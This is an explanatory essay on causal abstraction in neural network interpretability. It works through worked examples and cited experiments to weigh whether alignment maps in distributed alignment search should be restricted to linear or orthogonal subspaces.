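# Should causal alignment maps be restricted to linear subspaces?

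## What an alignment map is and where linearity enters

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network implements a particular algorithm. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine and alter a trained network's internal states to work out how it arrives at its outputs. A network's internal state is a long list of real numbers, while an algorithm has a few variables with readable values, such as "true" or "same". To compare them, a researcher needs an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the network's state in new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to a variable of the algorithm.

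Most published analyses use a linear alignment map. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers disagree about whether the restriction reflects how networks store information or only keeps the method manageable.

### Activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers computed between input and output are the hidden activations, and a neuron is one entry in a layer's vector. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation, overwrite some of them mid-run, and see how the output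 changes.

Modern language models are transformers, whose layout Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each later layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. These layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Finally, an unembedding step converts the last vector into a score for every possible next token. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A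 causal abstraction analysis of a language model often works on the single vector at one layer and token position. Below, h is that vector and d is its number of coordinates.

### Algorithms as causal models

The framework treats an algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from those before it. For example, the algorithm for logical "and" has two inputs, P and Q, each true or false. An intermediate variable V₁ copies P, another, V₂, copies Q, and the output is true when V₁ and V₂ are both true. These copies give the model internal variables that one can intervene on. Forcing V₁ to be true, whatever the value of P, shows what the algorithm would have done in that case.

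An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, but forces a variable to the value it would take on another input, the source. With base (false, true) and source (true, true), intervening on V₁ sets it to true, its value on the source, while the other variable keeps its base value, also true, so the output changes from false to true. We can do the same in a network by running it on the base, replacing part of an activation vector with what the source would have produced there, and then running the remaining layers.

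The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when matching interventions have matching effects. Exact agreement is rare in networks that solve complicated tasks, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network produces the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same output, so any further evidence has to come from pairs of different inputs.

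### A network with two neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes logical "and" on inputs x₁ and x₂, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden layer has two neurons and rotates the input by 20 degrees:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

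h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the network answers "true" when this number is positive.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 | true |

The network is right on all four inputs, but that doesn't show that it has parts that behave like V₁ and V₂. The obvious guess is that the first neuron plays the role of V₁. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's value of h₁ with the source's. The hidden layer becomes (0.60, 0.94) and the output is about −0.26, so the network's answer is "false", while the algorithm's is "true". This one failure shows that the algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the network under this alignment. It is easy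 to miss, because the swap gives the right answer for the other fifteen of the sixteen base-source pairs, for an IIA of about 94%.

We now rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees before making the exchange. The new coordinates, y₁ and y₂, equal x₁ and x₂, because the second rotation cancels the first. The base has coordinates (0, 1) and the source has (1, 1). Exchanging y₁ changes the base to (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives hidden activations of (0.60, 1.28). The output is about +0.08, which is the right answer, and the exchange gives the right answer for all sixteen pairs.

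Both tests use the same weights. The network contained a counterpart of V₁, but it lay along the direction (0.94, 0.34) in the plane of the two neurons, not in either neuron alone. An analyst who tested only individual neurons would have rejected a correct hypothesis.

### The alignment map and the value map

The example uses two functions that are easy to confuse. The alignment map, here a rotation, takes the activations (h₁, h₂) to the new coordinates (y₁, y₂). The value map gives the meaning of the assigned coordinates, so y₁ = 1 means that V₁ is true and y₁ = 0 means that it is false.

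Let φ be any alignment map. An interchange intervention applies φ to the base and source activations, replaces the base's k coordinates for the variable with the source's, and applies the inverse of φ to return to ordinary activations. The last step requires φ to be invertible. The value map relates the exchanged numbers to the exchanged value in the algorithm, and the intervention does not use it.

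Terminology varies between papers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the theory, calls φ a "bijective translation" and uses "alignment" for the assignment of variables together with the value maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls φ an "alignment function".

*Causal Abstraction* constructs the value map by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. For each input, it maps the assigned coordinates in the network to the value of the algorithm's variable. If two inputs produce the same coordinates but different values, no value map exists and the abstraction fails. Otherwise the result is a look-up table, which need not be linear.

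When a paper reports a "linear" alignment, the word describes only φ, and the value map can be arbitrarily irregular. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network by hand in which two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are zero when the inputs are the same, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The pair of neurons represents the variable "are x₁ and x₂ the same?", and the value map checks whether the two activations are equal. In this example φ is the identity map, which is linear, but the value map is a non-linear test.

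Geiger and colleagues' experiments on BERT, an early language model, provide a more consequential case. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. Using a linear alignment map, they found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with 100% IIA. A second rotation inside that subspace then split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace contained the two words, and the relation between them was computed in the value map. A linear map can therefore have a perfect IIA for a variable that the network has not yet computed at that point, which in this case became clear only after the second rotation.

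### Distributed alignment search

The correct rotation was obvious from the weights in the two-neuron network, but it is not in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains networks. "Distributed" refers to variables spread over many neurons.

1. Write the candidate algorithm as a causal model, and freeze the network so that its weights cannot change.
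2. Choose a site in the network, such as a layer, and the number of coordinates k to give each variable. The search takes these choices as fixed. Finding a good site can mean repeating the whole search at many sites, a cost that *PLOT* (2026) tries to reduce.
3. Draw many combinations of base and source inputs, and carry out each exchange in the algorithm to obtain the output it predicts.
4. Carry out the same exchange in the network: multiply the base and source activations by an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles), replace k coordinates of the base with those of the source, multiply by the inverse matrix, and let the network finish its run.
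5. Measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the matrix to reduce the gap. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the gap stops shrinking.
6. Compute the IIA, preferably on combinations that the search has not used.

The only target in this procedure is the final output. Sutter and colleagues observe that researchers using DAS mostly ignore how the value maps for intermediate variables are constructed, and treat a well-fitting φ as sufficient evidence for the abstraction. The BERT result therefore needed a further check.

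### The hierarchical equality task

The main test case for DAS is a task psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. A participant sees two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" if they match in only one. With letters standing for objects, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The task tests abstract reasoning because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons so far have not.

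The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair matches, and it outputs "true" when the two variables have the same value. Suppose an interchange intervention on the left variable uses (A, B, C, C) as its base and (D, D, E, F) as its source. In the base, only the right pair matches, so the answer is "false". The intervention replaces the base's value for the left variable with the source's value, which is "match". Both pairs then count as matching, so the answer should become "true", even though the base still contains A and B.

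Geiger and colleagues represented each object as a random vector and trained a three-layer feed-forward network on the task until it made no errors on unseen objects. They then ran DAS at each layer and compared it with two alignments that used whole neurons. The IIA figures below are for a network with sixteen neurons per layer; chance is about 0.50.

| Alignment for the two-variable algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
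|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation learned by DAS, 8 coordinates per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Best result of a search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The rotation turned a weak match into a perfect one at the first layer. A further test used DAS to split the subspace for the left pair, as in BERT, to see whether it held the first object's identity. The result was about 0.51, no better than chance, so the relation seems to exist separately from the objects in this network. The method did not succeed with every hypothesis. An alternative algorithm, which stores the first object's identity and does everything else in the last step, solves the task equally well in theory but scored around 0.50 in the first layer.

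The 100% is the best of three searches, and the paper measured it on the same data it used to fit the rotation. The search over neurons covered only groups of adjacent neurons, so 0.60 is not the best score that any set of neurons could achieve. This restriction also explains how the search could do worse than the neurons closest to the learned rotation. But when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment and scored it on held-out data, orthogonal maps again did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones.

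### From neurons to subspaces, and beyond

Early causal abstraction studies of neural networks assigned each variable its own group of neurons and searched through the possible groupings. Geiger and colleagues credit the older idea that groups of neurons are the wrong unit to Paul Smolensky's chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a founding collection of modern neural network research. On their account, Smolensky treated concepts as patterns over many neurons, each a weighted sum of single-neuron directions, and proposed that a change of coordinates could make the patterns visible. DAS searches for such a change of coordinates, and in the hierarchical equality network it found a rotation that worked where groups of neurons had failed.

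A rotation is one choice from a series of classes, each of which contains the one before:

| Class of alignment map | φ(h) | What an intervention exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | The activations of chosen neurons |
| Orthogonal | Qh, where Q preserves lengths and angles | The part of h that lies in one subspace |
| Invertible linear | Ah, where A is any invertible matrix | A quantity read along some directions and written along possibly different ones |
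| Any invertible function | φ(h) | Coordinates that may curve through activation space |

DAS papers use the term "rotation", but the standard software learns orthogonal matrices, which also include reflections. This does not affect what the method can find. An oblique map is linear and invertible but need not preserve angles, so it belongs to the third class. Non-linear maps need an architecture that can be run backwards, so Sutter and colleagues use reversible residual networks.

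A line of algebra shows what the linear classes have in common. Let M be the matrix that keeps the k exchanged coordinates and sets the others to zero. For any invertible linear map A, the activation after the intervention is

h_new = h_base + A⁻¹MA (h_source − h_base).

With a linear map A, one fixed matrix, A⁻¹MA, converts the difference between source and base into the edit. If A is the identity, this matrix is M itself and picks out neurons. If A is orthogonal, the matrix is the orthogonal projection onto a k-dimensional subspace, and the other d − k directions of the rotation do not affect the result. An implementation therefore does not need to learn the whole rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Llama language model, describes DAS as learning only a d × k matrix. With a non-linear map, no such fixed matrix exists in general, and the same difference between source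 and base can produce different edits at different points in activation space.

Each class in the table contains the one above it, so the best available IIA can only stay the same or rise as one moves down. A high score under a larger class is weaker evidence about the network, because more candidate maps could have produced it. The original DAS paper defines the method for any invertible φ but uses only rotations, noting that efficient implementation is harder for more general maps.

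The theory of causal abstraction does not settle which class of alignment maps to use. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a "suitable class" of maps, so a claim of implementation is incomplete without a specified class. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, and networks encode concepts in directions or linear subspaces, then rotations should be enough. But *Causal Abstraction* leaves the hypothesis out of the theory on the grounds that it might rule out meaningful structure. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, also treat the choice of class as an assumption about how networks encode information. Some such assumption seems hard to avoid, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm.

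## Deciding whether any restriction is needed

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, provided the network meets a few conditions. With such a map, a researcher would learn nothing from a perfect IIA that the network's ordinary outputs had not already shown. This is a drawback of leaving the map unrestricted, which a researcher who doesn't know how the network stores information might prefer to do so as not to miss anything.

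### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interchange interventions, the kind DAS uses, and has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
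- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one setting of the activations that makes the network give that answer, with no tie.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, the order of the layers can match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network solves the task, so it already agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

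Sutter and colleagues proved that the assumption that different inputs never share an activation almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, even though functions like ReLU can erase differences between inputs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that training preserves this property in decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. In billions of comparisons on six models, they also found no two prompts that shared an activation. Their proof requires smooth activation functions, and rounding a model's numbers to low precision can break the property. The assumption that every answer is reachable can also fail, because a model with a large vocabulary may have tokens that it can never rank first. This seems to be rare in practice.

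### Why the theorem holds

The two-neuron network for logical "and" is enough to show the idea. Consider a different algorithm for the same task. Its variable W records whether P and Q are the same, and its output is true when W and Q are both true. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. But the network doesn't compare its inputs at any point. It computes a weighted sum and checks whether the sum is large enough. An unrestricted map can still align W with a coordinate of the hidden layer:

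1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Let φ send each input's activation to its number written twice, so the new coordinates are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Assign the first coordinate to W. The value map is a look-up table in which 1 and 4 mean "same" and 2 and 3 mean "different".
2. Exchange the first coordinate, with (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. The result is (1, 2), which no input produces. The 1 identifies the source and the 2 identifies the base, so the pair determines what the algorithm predicts. The source makes W "same", the base makes Q true, and the answer should be "true".
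3. Let the inverse of φ send (1, 2) to some activation that no input produces and for which the network answers "true". The activation h = (1, 1) will do, because 1 + 1 − 1.8 is positive.
4. Repeat this for the other eleven mixed pairs, with a new activation each time, and define φ everywhere else in any way that keeps it invertible.

The IIA is now 100% for a variable that the network does not compute. The network only supplies activations that lead to each answer, and φ compares P with Q. No linear map could produce this result. With the base fixed at (0, 1), the output after a linear exchange depends on the source only through a weighted sum of the source's two inputs. The answer would have to be "true" when those inputs are equal and "false" when they differ, but no threshold on a weighted sum separates these cases.

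The general proof works the same way with infinitely many inputs. Only countably many activations occur, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give every activation its own number in every coordinate. A small enough change to an activation doesn't change the answer, so uncountably many activations lead to each answer, and there is always an unused one for the next mixed combination. When an algorithm has several steps, the proof builds one such map per layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry earlier variables forward.

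This proof shows that a map exists. Building it would require complete knowledge of the inputs and of how the network responds to every activation, and Sutter and colleagues themselves compare it to extreme overfitting. Experiments are needed to determine whether gradient descent can find anything similar and whether the result would work on new inputs.

### Flexible maps on the equality task

Sutter and colleagues compared their reversible residual networks (RevNets) with orthogonal maps and with alignments to individual neurons. Adding or widening layers makes a RevNet more flexible.

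On the hierarchical equality task, each map was fitted on 1.28 million interventions and tested on 10,000. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two-variable algorithm dropped in the third layer with orthogonal maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with a ten-layer RevNet. An analyst using orthogonal maps would report that the two equalities are available early in the network and hard to find by the third layer, while an analyst using RevNets would see no difference between layers.

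These scores could mean that the third layer still encodes the equalities in a nonlinear form that only a RevNet can recover, or that the RevNet computes them itself. Tests on untrained networks show that a RevNet can do this computation. With random weights, the most flexible maps exceeded 80% IIA in the first layer, where chance was about 50%. An untrained network has not learned to compare objects, but its activations contain information about them. A flexible φ can make the comparison, and its inverse can map the result to an activation that produces the required answer. This finding goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually as the networks were trained.

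The RevNets failed on the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, where IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. A follow-up suggests that the RevNet was too small. Fitted to only 1,000 interventions, it reached over 99% on those same interventions, but with the full 1.28 million it never got above 55% even on the data it was fitted to. Distances between data points help explain the difficulty. Among the inputs, the closest pair that differed in one of the two equalities was about twice as far apart as the closest pair that agreed on both. In the third layer, this ratio was about 45. Training had brought inputs that agree on both equalities close together without quite merging them, so the first object's identity was still present but very hard to extract.

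Sutter and colleagues also tested networks they had trained to use a chosen algorithm. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" when the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair matches too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns "true" if either condition holds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then returns "true" if both conditions hold. Some networks were trained to store the first algorithm's variables in set neurons of the second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's variables there. In that layer, linear maps gave near-perfect IIA for the algorithm the network had been trained to use, and only about 75% or 65% for the other one. RevNets gave almost perfect scores for both, so their scores no longer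 showed which algorithm a network had learned.

This is good evidence that too much flexibility makes the test uninformative, but weaker evidence for linear maps in particular. The training placed each variable in its own neurons, where linear maps can find it, and alignments to individual neurons also identified the right algorithm. The experiment does not show how well linear maps would work for a variable that a network stores in a curved form.

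### Flexible maps on language models

The indirect object identification task tests whether a language model can keep track of who gives something to whom. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the last words are "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm outputs the other person's name, so changing the variable should switch the answer.

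The models came from Pythia, a suite of open language models saved at many points in training. The researchers used four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and exchanged half of the coordinates at the middle layer. Only the two larger models (160 million and 410 million parameters) learned the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for all of them before any training, while the two smaller models scored lower after full training. The researchers suggest that the smaller models' activations bunch along a few directions, which makes the information harder to extract.

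For the 410-million-parameter model, the result depends on the map. The model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every step, so its score did not indicate what the model had learned. The orthogonal map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only for the fully trained model. Repeating the experiment on five training runs of the same model gave similar results, except that one run never learned the task and in another the search failed to find a good map.

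The test sentences in these experiments were new but reused names from the fitting data. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for fitting and a different set for testing, even the flexible maps failed on the untrained model. Their earlier success on that model seems to have depended on memorising particular names. On the fully trained model, the RevNet was still perfect on unseen names, and the orthogonal map scored reasonably well.

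The equality experiments suggest that testing maps on new inputs is not enough to make restrictions unnecessary. Objects in those tasks are random vectors, so practically every object in the test data was new, yet RevNets still scored above 80% on untrained networks and almost perfectly on the wrong algorithm. Testing on unseen inputs exposes maps that have memorised their data, but not maps that have learned a general rule the network does not use.

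### Why the restriction need not be linear

The theorem and the experiments together make a strong case for restricting the alignment map. They do not show that the map should be linear, because many other restrictions would also block the construction in the proof. Allowing only individual neurons would block it, but would also reject correct hypotheses, as happened with the two-neuron network. Allowing only invertible quadratic maps would block it too. One such map keeps h₁ and replaces h₂ with h₂ + ch₁², which bends the plane but is easy to undo. Quadratic maps on d coordinates have a fixed number of coefficients, whereas the proof requires the map to meet a separate condition for every mixed combination of inputs. With enough inputs, there will be algorithms that no such map can fit. Even a RevNet of fixed size is a restricted class, as its failure with the first object's identity shows.

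Theory can also lead to a restriction that allows some nonlinear maps and rules out some linear ones. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, started from coordinates already sorted into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. They found that the changes of coordinates certain to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks are invertible functions within each block, linear or not, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. Mixing coordinates from different blocks is not safe, even with a linear map such as a rotation. Suppose two binary variables have one coordinate each, and we replace the first coordinate with a record of whether the two differ. Setting the first variable to 0 now requires copying the second coordinate into the first, rather than fixing one coordinate at a constant. The result assumes that the blocks are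 already known, so it doesn't tell a researcher how to find them.

The best argument for linearity in these experiments is that linear IIA rose as the model got better at the task. An algorithm that solves a task can't be an exact abstraction of a network that fails at it, so a good class of maps should give poor scores in that case. But RevNets with one or two layers also reached perfect alignment only as training advanced. Linear IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map, too, can supply part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues write that the pattern inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify this intuition. They advise deciding case by case. In *Parasite Features*, they prove that even linear maps can align a network with an algorithm it does not use, as can rotations under stricter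 conditions.

A case for linear maps therefore needs support from outside the theorem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to older philosophical arguments that almost any physical system implements any computation. They explain that success at controlling the network can't provide this support, because under an unrestricted alignment every intervention already has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts.

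Support for a restriction could come from how the network works. If later layers can use only information that is laid out linearly, then a curved alignment describes something the network cannot use. Support could also come from evidence that the network stores the concept under study in a linear subspace, or from the purpose of the explanation. A researcher who wants to predict what a network will do on new inputs needs a class of maps whose alignments still hold on those inputs, and Geiger and colleagues think the right class may well differ across kinds of systems or tasks.

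## Judging the argument from the additive residual stream

One argument for linear maps in particular comes from the design of transformers. Layers read from the residual stream and add to it through weight matrices. This design doesn't favor any one set of coordinates for the stream, so a researcher has no reason to expect a variable to sit in a single neuron and should search over linear combinations of neurons.

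### The stream as a sum

Let hᵢ be the stream at one token position before layer i, and let Fᵢ be the function that layer i computes. The update is

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ).

An attention layer also reads the streams at other positions, which this notation leaves out. After three layers the stream is

h₃ = h₀ + F₀(h₀) + F₁(h₁) + F₂(h₂),

where h₀ is the token's embedding. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. What a layer writes stays in the sum until another layer cancels it by writing its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. The design is unusual. Even ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, apply non-linear functions to the stream or whenever they access it.

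Leaving normalisation aside for now, each layer has the form F(h) = W g(Rh). The reading matrix R takes information from the stream, g stands for everything non-linear inside the layer, and the writing matrix W converts the result into a vector to add to the stream.

### Changing the coordinates

For any invertible d × d matrix A, we can replace the embedding h₀ with Ah₀, every writing matrix W with AW, and every reading matrix R, including the unembedding matrix, with RA⁻¹.

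The first layer now reads RA⁻¹Ah₀ = Rh₀, which is what it read before. Its non-linear part therefore gives the same result, and the layer writes A times its old output. The stream becomes Ah₀ + AF₀(h₀) = Ah₁. The same happens at every later layer, and the unembedding matrix cancels A at the end. The new network gives every token the same score as the old one, although all the numbers in its stream may be different. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses this construction to prove that nobody can recover a model's exact unembedding matrix from its outputs alone.

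For example, let h = (1, 2) and let a layer read 3h₁ + h₂, which is 5. Let A replace the first coordinate with the sum of both, so the stream becomes (3, 2). The adjusted reading weights are (3, −2), and 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 is again 5.

The derivation depends less on addition than the argument's name suggests. The cancellation needs only linear reading and writing, and a similar proof works for a model without residual connections if its last layer is linear. The addition does force all layers to use the same A, because they all write to the same sum.

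### From the symmetry to a class of maps

The two networks do the same calculation in every layer, so a test of whether a network implements an algorithm should give the same result for both. If φ is a good alignment map for the old network, the matching map for the new one is φ(A⁻¹h), which undoes A and then applies φ. A class of maps that contains φ should therefore also contain this map.

Alignments to single neurons fail this requirement. In the example, a variable stored in the first coordinate of the old stream is the difference between the two coordinates of the new one, so a search over single neurons would find it in only one of the two networks. Invertible linear maps meet the requirement because one linear map followed by another is still linear.

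But other classes of maps also meet this requirement. An invertible quadratic map is still quadratic after a linear change of coordinates, and any invertible function is still invertible. The invertible linear maps are the smallest class that meets the requirement and includes single-neuron alignments. The symmetry is therefore a reason to allow at least the linear maps, but excluding nonlinear maps requires another reason, such as the danger of overly flexible maps.

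Separately trained networks seem to use different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different random starts. It used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rebuilds the activations from it. An autoencoder trained on one copy did worse on another than predicting the average activation would. After one rotation, fitted on a single batch of data, it did almost as well as on the original copy. A result about neuron 17 in one copy is therefore little evidence about neuron 17 in another. A few coordinates could still have a special role within each copy.

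### The effect of normalisation

Transformers normalise the stream before a layer reads it. In many current models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Up to a constant, the layer reads Rh/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. After the change of coordinates it reads

RA⁻¹Ah/‖Ah‖ = Rh/‖Ah‖.

The matrices still cancel, but the length is now that of Ah rather than h. In the example, A lengthens (1, 2) from about 2.24 to 3.61 and shortens (1, −1) from about 1.41 to 1. No fixed adjustment to the weights can correct both. The symmetry remains exact only if A multiplies every length by the same constant, which makes A an orthogonal matrix or a nonzero multiple of one.

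Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that every orthogonal matrix leaves the network's function unchanged, a property they call computational invariance. RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, which must first be moved into the next reading matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the preceding writing matrices, so that the network behaves like one with RMSNorm.

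The invariance holds in practice. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to rotate the stream of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and delete its least important directions. This removed up to 25% of the parameters while keeping 99% of the model's performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same property to run language models with 4-bit numbers.

Orthogonal maps, which DAS searches, are therefore the smallest class that includes single-neuron alignments and respects the exact symmetry of a transformer with RMSNorm. This does not rule out oblique maps. A larger class can also respect the symmetry, and an oblique change of coordinates changes only the strength of what a layer reads.

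### Additive outputs without additive concepts

It is tempting to go further and infer that, because the stream is a sum of layer outputs, it must also be a sum of concepts. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues against this. Suppose we add a vector v to the stream at h₁. If effects simply added up, the stream two layers later would be h₃ + v. It is actually

h₁ + v + F₁(h₁ + v) + F₂(h₂′),

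where h₂′ is the altered stream that the last layer reads. F₁ and F₂ are non-linear, so their outputs can change in ways that have no simple relation to v. The note adds that one can also write a network without residual connections as a sum over its layers, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. It recommends judging methods that assume linearity by their results, while allowing that residual connections may make it easier for networks to learn functions on which additive edits work.

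DAS avoids part of this problem because it measures the network's final output and does not assume that effects add up. It does assume that a linear map can separate the variables, which additivity does not guarantee. A layer could write a two-dimensional vector whose angle encodes one variable and whose length encodes another. The update equation and the change-of-basis symmetry would still hold, but no linear map could exchange the angle without changing the length.

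Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) show in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer can learn a task without making the answer linearly available. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the activations formed the circular pattern known from earlier work on such tasks, and there the linear classifier succeeded. The low classifier accuracy in the other runs suggests, as Saurez and colleagues argue, that any pressure towards linear encoding comes from how later parts of the network read the stream. It does not prove that a linear alignment map would fail, because the value map can be non-linear.

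### Coordinates that training singles out

The symmetry concerns what a network computes, and training need not preserve it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model whose stream had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, whereas large features should be spread over many coordinates if none were special. Researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis.

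To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. It was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They then looked for the cause:

- Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the extreme values.
- Rotating that modified model's weights after training barely changed its loss, so the finished model did not depend on its original coordinates.
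- Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original. With one shared rotation, the extreme values appeared in the coordinates the layers computed in and disappeared from the stream.

This left Adam, the usual method for training language models, as the main suspected cause. Adam sets the size of each weight's update from that weight's own past gradients, so its path depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. In a matrix-fitting experiment in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but changed ordinary gradient descent's solution only by rounding error.

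Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested the suspicion directly by training the same 12-million-parameter language model with two methods. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed at about the normal value throughout training with momentum gradient descent, which took around 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence about Adam in a small model, but other training methods can also produce extreme values. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, compared six training methods and found that Shampoo produced the largest values relative to the median.

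A coordinate can be large without being a variable of an algorithm. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found coordinates that were large for nearly all tokens in several open models, including versions of Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. These coordinates hardly depend on the input. They lengthen the vector, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates, and the learned scales then reduce the large ones to almost nothing. They seem mainly to control scale. However, Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that some learned features line up with the extreme coordinates in their model.

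Privileged coordinates therefore weaken the argument's premise more than its conclusion. The coordinates of a trained stream are not interchangeable, so testing single neurons is reasonable. But the linear class already contains those alignments, and the evidence gives no reason to expect most variables to lie in single neurons. Privileged coordinates also pose a risk for interchange interventions. If the exchanged subspace overlaps with an extreme coordinate whose value differs between base and source, the exchange changes the length of the whole vector, which changes how strongly everything else in the vector affects the next layer. An analyst should check for this before attributing the effect to the variable.

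### Where the symmetry holds

Inside an MLP layer, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which breaks the symmetry. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0), and the rotation no longer cancels. For ReLU, McCann lists only two kinds of change that we can undo in the neighbouring weights: reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Neither mixes neurons, so the argument gives no reason to prefer subspaces to neurons here.

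The same problem arises in the state of a standard recurrent network, which is the vector it carries from each step of a sequence to the next. Some of these networks apply a non-linear function to each coordinate of the state. Others use gates, which keep a different fraction of each coordinate. A rotation would mix coordinates that the network treats separately.

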